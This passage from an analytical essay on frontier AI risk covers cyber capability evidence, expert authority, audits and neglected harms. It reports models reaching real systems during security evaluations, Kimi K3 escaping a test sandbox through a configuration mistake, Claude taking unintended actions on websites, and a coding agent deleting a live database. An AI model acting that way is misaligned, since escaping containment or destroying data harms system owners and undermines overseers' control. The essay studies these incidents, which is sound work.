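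The samples are also far too small to show how often rare events happen. By a common statistical rule, if an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). If Bousetouane had run his 10,000 turns without a disaster, the rate could still have been as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the hypothetical office assistant, which performs 10 million tasks a year, would cause 3,000 disasters a year.

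Ordinary mistakes can kill many people in high-stakes settings such as military targeting, but estimating that danger requires evidence from the setting itself.

### HAWK and Kimi: changes in capability

Nobody can ethically give real attackers a better model to study the effects. The clearest recent evidence that dangerous capabilities are real comes from a case in which no attack took place.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers built it to resist future quantum computers, and the American standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

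HAWK depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme. They didn't know whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently, and Claude found one. It roughly halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but restoring their original security would mean doubling the key length, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

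The attack did no damage because nobody had deployed HAWK. In the risk chain, the chance of success rose greatly, but there were no targets. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it in July. NIST reviews schemes to find such flaws before they are adopted. If a criminal had found this flaw after banks and governments had adopted HAWK, patching software or choosing better passwords would not have helped, and those institutions would have had to change or replace the scheme.

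Even this achievement depended on the setting. The researcher ran several copies of Claude together, with mathematical software and access to published papers. One copy dropped the key idea too early, and another found a way to use it.

The setting mattered even more in a second project, on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Claude at first would not work on it, on the grounds that there was nothing easy to find. It made progress after a researcher complained that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Testers who stopped at the first attempt would have reported that Claude could not do the task.

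Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) judges the HAWK attack to be much better evidence of capability than the improved attack on AES. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish, and others can check that it works. The AES attack still needs an impossible amount of data and doesn't work against the full cipher.

To make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking, the Chinese AI company Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning environments before publishing its weights in autumn 2026. The model scored 81% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without these precautions, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*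 (2026).

So a developer can reduce a dangerous ability in the model itself, and Moonshot meant to do so without losing general coding skill. But the cut removed only about a sixth of the 57.5 points that the new model would otherwise have gained over the old one. It doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, yet an attacker who could try twice would still succeed about 96% of the time if the attempts were independent. The real figure would probably be lower, because some targets are hard every time.

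The comparison also measures only test scores, so it can't show whether the filtering prevented any attacks. Anyone with the weights can try to train the missing skills back in. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has warned that the hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

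### Old weaknesses and faster attackers

In June 2026 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier AI could transform hacking within months. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

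On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using tools that security professionals had written to test clients' defences. They ran these tools on cheap open models, or on commercial models through resellers who had obtained access illegally. Attackers reportedly used one of the tools to compromise the European Commission in October.

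The NCSC's account, quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), strongly supports the critics who stress context. According to the agency, none of the weaknesses that attackers exploited was new, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. An organisation with up-to-date software and well-guarded passwords would have faced little risk from most of these attacks, regardless of how the model behind them scored on capability tests.

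But the agency also described "an uplift in capability". The tools work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively, learn from their failures immediately and cost little to run on many targets. These statements are compatible because AI can increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed without any new method of attack.

Changes in capability also changed the context. The NCSC gave the example of a forgotten credential left somewhere it shouldn't be. It might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI tool can find it in minutes. The credential was always a weakness, but it did little harm while attackers had no time to look for it, and many organisations had been relying on that, probably without realising it.

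Better security would have stopped most of these break-ins, and many would probably not have been worth attempting without cheap, capable models, so it makes little sense to attribute one share of them to the models and another to bad security.

The NCSC's finding applies only to detected attacks. The agency described current tools as noisy and easy to detect, and warned that future ones might not be. Quiet attacks that exploit unknown flaws would be less likely to appear in its evidence, so the share of attacks that are preventable may be lower than its cases suggest.

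A week later, it emerged that two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and told organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to patch within hours. Attackers' use of AI in autumn 2026 is therefore a poor guide to the most that AI can do. The NCSC's response is also close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had proposed, since the agency used a capability test to warn defenders in advance.

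### Tests that reached the outside world

In 2026 several capability tests, which are meant to be a safe substitute for real use, had effects outside the laboratory. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin reported in September that they mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records that Kimi K3 used a configuration mistake to reach the internet from a supposedly sealed test environment in Britain, without doing direct harm. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

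A test also has a deployment context, so the formula for expected harm applies to it as it does to a product. N is the number of test runs, and p is probably higher than in ordinary use, because testers in a hacking exercise tell the model to attack. The isolation of the test environment determines q. If someone leaves a gap in that isolation, the model can break into a stranger's computer during an exercise meant only to measure its abilities.

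Frontier-risk researchers could fairly count these incidents as support for their concerns. Nobody asked the models to act on outside systems, and a more capable model is better at finding a gap that lets it do so. The critics can reply that the gaps were in the test set-up, and that a test score would not have revealed them. Both points are right. Developers can't solve the problem just by testing less, since they would then know less about what their models can do. They need to assess the test environment as carefully as they would a product, and reassess it for each stronger model.

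### Two predictions against the record

In 2023 Stilgoe described the risks of frontier AI as "mostly imaginary". Anderljung and colleagues held a similar view of the models then on the market, but as a forecast about hacking, Stilgoe's description has turned out wrong. By the end of 2026, criminals and governments were using AI agents to break into organisations, and models had gained access to real systems that their testers never meant them to use.

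The evidence on the worst harms is still inconclusive. None of these cases comes near the scale of damage that concerned Shevlane and colleagues. The HAWK attack makes it more plausible that a model could find a flaw with consequences on that scale, but it has no bearing on engineered pandemics. Three years without a catastrophe is also weak evidence, because the models that might cause one have existed for only a small part of that time.

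Capability alone does not predict harm either. The most impressive attack in these cases, on HAWK, harmed nobody, and much of the damage the NCSC saw came from attackers using cheap open models, which tend to be some months behind the leading ones. Few frontier-risk researchers would say outright that capability alone predicts harm, but a release decision based mainly on test scores comes close to assuming it.

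Capability seems to have predicted when harm became possible better than how much harm followed. Attackers presumably could not have run these campaigns with the open models of 2023, however badly their victims maintained their servers. Once capable enough models were cheap and widely available, the number of attacks depended on who wanted to use them and how many old weaknesses remained unfixed.

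## Whose expertise decides what is safe

The developer of a frontier model usually decides whether it is safe enough to release, based on evidence about the model and the setting in which it will be used. Critics object that developers have this authority partly because officials treat them as the only people who know enough to exercise it. Whether this objection is fair depends on what developers' expertise misses and how much of the work other people could do.

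### How developers came to be the experts

Cost is part of the explanation. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, less than a decade ago a handful of graphics chips could train a language model, and a university lab could in theory have made the breakthrough that led to GPT. OpenAI made it instead, in 2018. Training a leading model now costs far more than a university can spend, so academics mostly study models that companies choose to show them.

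Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessors rely on public information and products that anyone can use. These rarely reveal the exact conditions of a company's test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. When a developer grants deeper access, it is usually under a one-off contract whose terms few outsiders see. The developer can then strongly influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

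Developers also write the thresholds in their safety frameworks and judge whether a model has crossed them. California's law and the EU's Code of Practice have since made this approach part of public policy. Companies first used it to regulate themselves, though lawmakers may have adopted it on its merits.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, examines how companies present their authority to the public by comparing two essays from 2024, one by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and one about ten times as long by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He finds that both men make prophecies after saying they are not prophets, and that both treat the arrival of human-level AI as inevitable. Both also admit some risks within a hopeful story and make their companies look indispensable without presenting them as businesses. Barkett also cites Ferretti's (2021) argument that governments have left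 too much to self-regulation because companies persuaded them that nobody else had the technical knowledge to govern AI.

Two essays can't show that anyone was persuaded, and Barkett makes no claim about how readers responded to them. A company may also be right that it knows its own model best.

How much this matters depends on whether the developers' advantage comes from knowledge or from ownership. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for a university keeps her skills but loses access to the unreleased models, the training data and the internal test results. If she could assess the next model just as well once OpenAI restored her access, the company's advantage is mostly access, which a government could order it to share. If the knowledge is spread across the hundreds of people who built the model, such an order would achieve less.

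### What engineers miss

In its first progress report, published in September 2023, the newly renamed Frontier AI Taskforce announced that the British government was hiring technical AI experts "at start-up speed" and appealed for more of them, along with more "leading technical organisations". In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* (2023), Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, and Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with data, agreed that the government needed technical expertise but objected that it seemed to be looking for little else.

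Vallor and Luger compared AI with cars. Engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average man and assumed that the designs would protect women equally well. Vallor and Luger say that women died at vastly higher rates as a result, but give no figure. Designing a safe car also takes people who know how crashes injure different bodies, how drivers behave and what they can see, and people who can weigh the legal and political trade-offs.

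Their other example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. Its designers failed to make sure it was accurate on darker skin. During the Covid pandemic, it routinely missed dangerously low oxygen in some of the people the disease harmed most.

Some invented numbers show how competent engineers could approve such a device. Suppose it misses a dangerous drop in 4% of light-skinned patients and 12% of dark-skinned ones, and the regulator accepts a miss rate of up to 5%. If nine in ten of the test patients have light skin, the measured rate is

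0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 12% = 4.8%

and the device passes. If the two groups are the same size, the rate is 8% and it fails. The engineers' measurements are correct both times. The result turns on who was in the sample, which a doctor or a patient might be quicker to ask about than a specialist in optics. But making a sensor that works on all skin is still a job for the specialist in optics, so the example is a case for adding expertise and not for swapping one kind for another.

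The comparison fits a model that reads drug charts or screens benefit claims, where errors may fall mostly on one group. It fits less well with a test of whether a model can help to design a virus, because that test doesn't average results over patients. Even there, Vallor and Luger would want experts on people as well as on AI. They point out that tired and distracted staff make mistakes in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and that a hacker's most attractive target is often psychological.

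Vallor and Luger also argue that some questions about safety have no technical answer. The summit's organisers wanted to stop bad actors from using AI to cause "significant harm" and to keep advanced systems aligned with "our values and intentions". Vallor and Luger ask which technical expert can judge what harm is significant to somebody else, and whose values "our" refers to. They also ask for whom the risk is low when organisers leave "low risk" systems out of a summit.

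It is hard to dispute that testing a model cannot determine how much harm is acceptable. California's law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and no experiment on a model could have produced that threshold. But it was chosen by a legislature that voters can replace. The argument has more force against a company that decides for itself how much risk to other people is acceptable.

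Vallor and Luger direct BRAID, a publicly funded programme that brings arts and humanities researchers into work on responsible AI, and they offered it as a model for the government to follow. Their own interest doesn't make them wrong, but it suggests that engineers are not the only experts who see a need for more people from their own fields.

In the summer of 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*) that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and that "only a sociotechnical approach" could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. They noted that big companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

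Lazar and Nelson meant potential dangers as well as current ones, so it would be wrong to dismiss them as uninterested in the future. Their "only" is too strong if it means that technical work achieves nothing without social analysis, because Kimi became somewhat worse at hacking when Moonshot took cybersecurity material out of its training data. The word is easier to defend if it means that technical work alone is not enough. The break-ins of autumn 2026 support that reading, since they mostly exploited old and fixable weaknesses.

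### Studies of the people who study safety

If the people who decide what is safe think alike, it would help to know where they learned to. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, set out to explain how the AI safety community forms and keeps itself going. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge. They looked for it in four places:

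- web forums and career advice, through which newcomers join;
- forecasts of how AI will develop;
- AI safety research;
- prize competitions.

They trace the community's founding ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future; and to the study of existential risk. Funding helped these ideas spread, notably money given in 2022 by the FTX Future Fund, which closed when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. An official who consults someone from each might therefore hear the same view from three people who learned it on the same forum, and mistake this for independent agreement.

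Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in any depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is more inward-looking than AI ethics, which also has its own conferences and shared convictions. The history of an idea also doesn't settle whether it is true. For example, people on those forums worried about AI-assisted hacking, which has since happened.

A closed community has trouble catching its own mistakes. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems' aims and behaviour acceptable to people. None cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attack test of its main claim. The sample is small, and Navaie coded it alone as a pilot for a larger study, but the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with such checks is still only 28%. Nine of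 the ten papers did discuss their own limitations in some substance.

Silva's *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, is the largest study of what the field publishes. According to the paper, companies design their frameworks internally, without consulting the communities that their models affect, and most of the frameworks have no threshold for racial discrimination. The two exceptions are NVIDIA's, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale and refers it to an ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory results. As Silva and Oduro describe them, neither gives the people discriminated against any part in the decision.

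Silva and Oduro take their theory from Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he stood for all humanity. They expected researchers to do something similar when deciding what counts as a catastrophe. They wrote down three expectations and the results that would contradict each, then used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025.

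Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total and overtook ethics papers in the last year. The two fields also relied on different evidence.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

According to this table, safety researchers at these conferences almost never learn about harm from the people who might suffer it. Ethics researchers do so about ten times as often, but still in only around one paper in ten. Handing safety to the ethics community to widen the expertise would probably still leave a good deal of benchmarking.

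Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers in the sample are mainly about biological risk, dangerous-capability tests, scheming by models or ways to control them. Nearly three quarters are about interpreting models, attacking them or training them to behave. Companies mostly describe the tests they use for release decisions in their own reports, so the conference papers are a poor guide to how those tests work. OpenAI's study of biological information, for instance, did observe people using a model.

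Some of the findings about race also follow partly from the definitions. None of the safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities, but the classifier labelled papers on social bias as ethics unless they treated it mainly as a frontier-safety problem. A paper on how chatbots treat Black users would therefore usually have counted as an ethics paper. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this problem and say their argument doesn't rest on the labels. Their evidence on where papers appear is stronger. Three ethics conferences published 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of the 254 that focused on race.

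In one group of papers, researchers found that toxicity filters, hate-speech detectors and alignment training, all meant to make language models safer, harmed some users, especially speakers of African American English. They presented the work as ethics, so a safety team that reads only safety papers could miss a fault in its own safeguards.

### Whom European texts entrust with safety

Official documents show more directly who gets authority. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, compared three EU texts: the 2019 ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission, the 2024 AI Act and the 2025 general-purpose AI code. They read each text closely and coded passages under eight headings, including whom the text treats as responsible for governing AI.

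| Text | Legal force | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics guidelines, 2019 | None | Developers, executives, regulators and citizens, with European institutions and civil society sharing the work |
| AI Act, 2024 | Binding | Mostly the companies that provide or deploy AI, and individuals through "AI literacy" |
| Code of practice, 2025 | Voluntary | The companies that sign, which design, monitor and report under the EU AI Office's oversight |

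Oleart and Flores Moleón see a drift from open deliberation towards paperwork across the three texts. The expert group had warned that no code could replace ethical reasoning about a particular context. Under the code of practice, a company earns trust by documenting its model, its test results and any external reviews. Oleart and Flores Moleón call the attitude behind this shift technosolutionism, the habit of treating social problems as technical ones. They connect it with lobbying in Brussels, on which technology companies spend more than any other industry.

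Part of the critics' case mistakes a duty for a privilege. A law that makes a factory owner responsible for fumes does not give him authority over air quality. Laws also seldom name the businesses they regulate, so the absence of the big technology companies' names from the AI Act means less than the critics suggest.

They have a stronger case against one commitment in the code, under which each signatory defines its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk. Setting those criteria means judging what risks other people should have to bear, and Vallor and Luger say technical knowledge can't settle that kind of question. The AI Office supervises the result, and the Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act. But the company sets the criteria first, and the regulator then has to persuade it to change them.

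The 2019 guidelines are an awkward model for advocates of wider participation, because they gave a role to the most people but were not binding. Oleart and Flores Moleón report that other scholars dismissed them as "ethics washing", watered down to suit industry, which had members in the expert group. The later texts named fewer responsible actors, and the Act added penalties. Citizens may well be safer under a law that gives them no role but allows developers to be fined than under guidelines that invite them to take part.

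Reading the texts also can't establish who shaped them. Oleart and Flores Moleón describe the code as co-produced with industry, but outside experts chaired the work on its safety chapter. One of the chairs was Marietje Schaake, and Oleart and Flores Moleón cite her book on the threat that technology companies pose to democracy. Showing that companies captured the code would require comparing its successive drafts with what the companies asked for.

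### Skill, access and who asks the questions

Frontier-risk researchers can reply that wider participation doesn't help with some of the difficulties of safety testing. Navaie explains that most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, while a safety researcher has to show that it won't do something, even when clever people try to make it. That takes testers who are skilled at making systems fail, and sometimes access to the model's internal workings as well as its answers. Anthropic's model made progress on the weakened AES cipher only after a researcher worked out that it was giving up too soon. A panel of citizens would probably have recorded that the model could not do the task.

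Critics reply that a test can be technically excellent and still measure the wrong thing. In the radiology study described earlier, the researchers could see that a more accurate set-up was also more dangerous only because a radiologist had marked which mistakes could hurt a patient. Expertise in language models would not have enabled them to make those judgements. But the second radiologist often disagreed with the first, so consulting the relevant experts doesn't guarantee a single right answer.

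The dispute is easier to manage if the work is divided into three tasks. Testing whether a model can help with pathogens takes biologists, AI engineers and access to the model. Deciding which failures matter takes people who know the setting, such as nurses, network administrators or benefits claimants. Deciding how much risk is acceptable takes someone with authority to decide for others, usually an elected government. Developers now do much of all three, and they have a good claim to the first. Navaie wants far stricter technical standards, but also wants affected communities to be able to inspect and contest the evidence. Specialists could still run the experiments under that arrangement.

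Governments have tried to depend less on developers by hiring their own specialists. The Taskforce that Vallor and Luger criticised became what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, whose tests gave British officials their own evidence on hacking in 2026. A state that wants to check a developer's claims needs engineers who can dispute those claims, and it can find such engineers most quickly by recruiting from the same small pool as the developer. The Taskforce's hiring complicates Vallor and Luger's criticism because it made the government more independent of the companies, although the government still relied on the same kind of knowledge.

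METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a similar case. Public disagreement from an outside body, such as METR's, is a real check on a company, but METR was judging whether Anthropic had correctly applied its own thresholds.

### Outside auditors

The fullest plan for such checks is *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues want independent organisations to use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and assess their practices. They argue that publishing more would not be enough, because companies have good reasons to keep some details secret and most readers could not interpret them anyway. Investors already trust auditors to examine private accounts for them.

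The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more for themselves and look at the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and say the leading developers should reach the second soon. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now a determined company could mislead its auditor even in a good audit.

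Much of the plan deals with conflicts of interest. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Auditors could set their own criteria instead of checking only the tests the company had picked. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The plan doesn't settle who should pay. The company being audited usually does, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which already test AI models or other products, so their employers could gain from a larger market for audits.

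By the end of the year, part of the idea had reached the White House. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

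The accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed some with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls;
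- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The promises remain voluntary. The companies had four weeks to find auditors, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent challenges for their plan is to increase the number of audit providers quickly without lowering quality. Illinois will make audits compulsory, but not until 2028.

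The controls are also fairly narrow. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report that quotes the White House statement, they are to monitor models' alignment so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is a sensible priority after a year in which several models did that, but it is work for security engineers. An auditor could do it perfectly without learning whether a hospital's staff trust the model too much.

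Brundage and colleagues define the job more broadly. They want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. An auditor can't assess addiction without psychologists or people who work with addicts. But they ask auditors for expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. They would let a firm that lacks some of this expertise bring in partners, who could include a psychologist or a patients' group if the standards called for one.

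Independence from developers therefore doesn't widen the expertise by itself. Financial auditors are independent of the companies they inspect, but they have the same training and apply the same accounting rules as the companies' accountants. That shared background lets them spot a false entry but doesn't prompt them to ask whether the rules leave out something that matters to the company's neighbours. Similarly, an independent laboratory that repeated the oximeter test with the same mix of patients would get 4.8% again and certify the device. It would find the problem only if it was free to choose other patients and someone on the team thought to ask for them.

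## Which harms the frontier agenda leaves out

Auditors and testers usually look for problems within a remit that someone else has written. Critics say the remit of frontier AI is too narrow, but they mean different things. Some say that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from harm AI is already doing. Others say that institutions set up to deal with frontier AI leave that harm out of their remits, regardless of what people are worried about. Still others say that companies gain from the focus on catastrophe.

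The journal *Nature* made all of these complaints in a June 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a paper on how people assess risk in public, uses the editorial as its main example of critics who want to push existential risk aside. But some of the complaints could be true even if others were false. A government could worry more than ever about biased hiring software and still give its AI institute no power to deal with it. A company could profit from fear of AI while newspapers kept reporting the faults in its products.

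### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out other worries

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments that are the most direct test of the attention claim. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split equally between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

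Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was to happen within ten years, and how much it would matter. Compared with the control group, people who had read about catastrophe changed their ratings as follows.

| Rating | First measured | Repeated in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
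| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so many that a few will seem to be confirmed by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two increases in the top row and the February increase in the second row stood out clearly from chance. The fall of 0.42 is the only result that looks like diversion, but it just missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it.

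People worried about existential risk welcomed the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the finding but objects to Hoes's description of existential risk on social media as "sci-fi doom". The post treats the phrase as a sign that any bias she had would have favoured the opposite result. Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

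Her caution is justified, because the critics are mostly worried about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, says the experiments count against diversion in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

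A questionnaire participant can rate every danger 9 out of 10, but a parliamentary committee has limited time. Suppose a committee spends ten days a year on AI, all of them on present harms, and then adds catastrophic risks to its agenda. If it doubles its time on AI to 20 days and splits them equally, present harms keep their ten days. If it splits the original ten days equally, present harms lose five. In both cases, their share of the committee's AI time falls from 100% to 50%, so a falling share doesn't prove that time was diverted from present harms. The same caution applies to Silva and Oduro's finding that safety papers had overtaken ethics papers at AI conferences.

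There was little sign that fear of extinction diverted American institutions' attention from AI's current harms in 2023, when that fear first reached the front pages. President Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year as a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. However, the order was revoked within hours of Biden leaving office, and nobody knows what the foundations would have given if people had talked less about extinction.

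The risk of extinction may also hold the public's attention less well than critics assume. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They say campaigns built around existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement.

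*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a much stronger version of the diversion claim. It argues that policymakers are devoting attention and money to controls that nobody can design until the threatening system exists, while the public accepts present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting an apocalypse. It calls for governance to turn to lost jobs, bias and the concentration of computing power. The claim about design is too sweeping. Testers can find out whether today's models can break into a network before any superintelligence exists, and British officials have already used such tests to warn defenders.

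### What institutions leave to others

At the 2023 Bletchley summit, three of the four roundtables on risk covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth covered the effects of frontier AI on society, including elections and bias. The organisers had said beforehand that they did not mean to play down misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but that national governments and existing international processes could deal with these better.

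The organisers deliberately kept the agenda narrow and left other harms for others to address. Officials were evidently aware of those harms, since the government's discussion paper for the summit covered bias, jobs and the quality of public information. Critics could more fairly ask whether anyone else did the remaining work. In Europe, much of it fell to the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which have been postponed.

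Most later reports on frontier AI have had a wider scope than the summit. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, complain that landmark international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness. This is too harsh on their own example, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which has sections on bias, jobs, privacy and the environment.

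The World Internet Conference report of November 2026, which Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led, goes further. It sorts risks into five areas: misuse and crime, false information, failures of critical systems, gradual effects on society, and catastrophe. It says the first three have already done considerable harm, and that effects on employment and education are building up. It treats the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe as poorly understood. Its examples are mostly mundane, such as a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in July 2025 and a fake video in which an Irish presidential candidate appeared to withdraw from the race.

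But a report's scope can also exclude a harm because of the system that causes it. The report covers systems at the frontier of capability, so it leaves out a case where an old, simple program wrongly stops someone's benefits, though it might include the same mistake by a leading model. Adding more kinds of harm to a frontier report would not bring the older program into scope.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer a thought experiment in which everyone takes AI safety to cover only catastrophes from future systems. Researchers who study present systems would have to show that their work reduced future catastrophes before it counted as safety work. Politicians would leave experts on present harms out of their discussions of safety. Companies could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation, which critics call safety-washing. The two-day Bletchley summit came fairly close to this scenario.

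### Military use

The World Internet Conference report explicitly excludes military uses of frontier AI as outside its research focus, though it acknowledges that they bring serious risks and are an important part of governing the technology. The report appeared about nine months after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, a conflict in which AI helped choose targets.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes how Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook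 India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to a June report in The Next Web, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Until the findings are published, outsiders cannot say how much the software was to blame, but a capability test would miss all of the disputed causes. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If checking each target against recent evidence took half an hour, checking a thousand would take 500 hours of work, which would need about 21 people working for the full 24 hours. Whether a headquarters has those people, and whether anyone listens to them, depends on the organisation, not the model.

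Frontier AI laws would not have covered the strike either. California's law covers only certain kinds of incident, regardless of how many people die, and excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. The EU's AI Act, which critics often prefer because it regulates uses, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

This is the clearest case of a severe present harm that falls outside the frontier agenda, but it doesn't support the claim about attention. The war was well known, and people who worry about extinction did not keep it out of the laws. Governments usually exempt their armed forces from rules on civilian technology. A group with contributors from Chinese companies, European universities and a United Nations agency might also have struggled to agree on a chapter about war.

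### Who gains from the agenda

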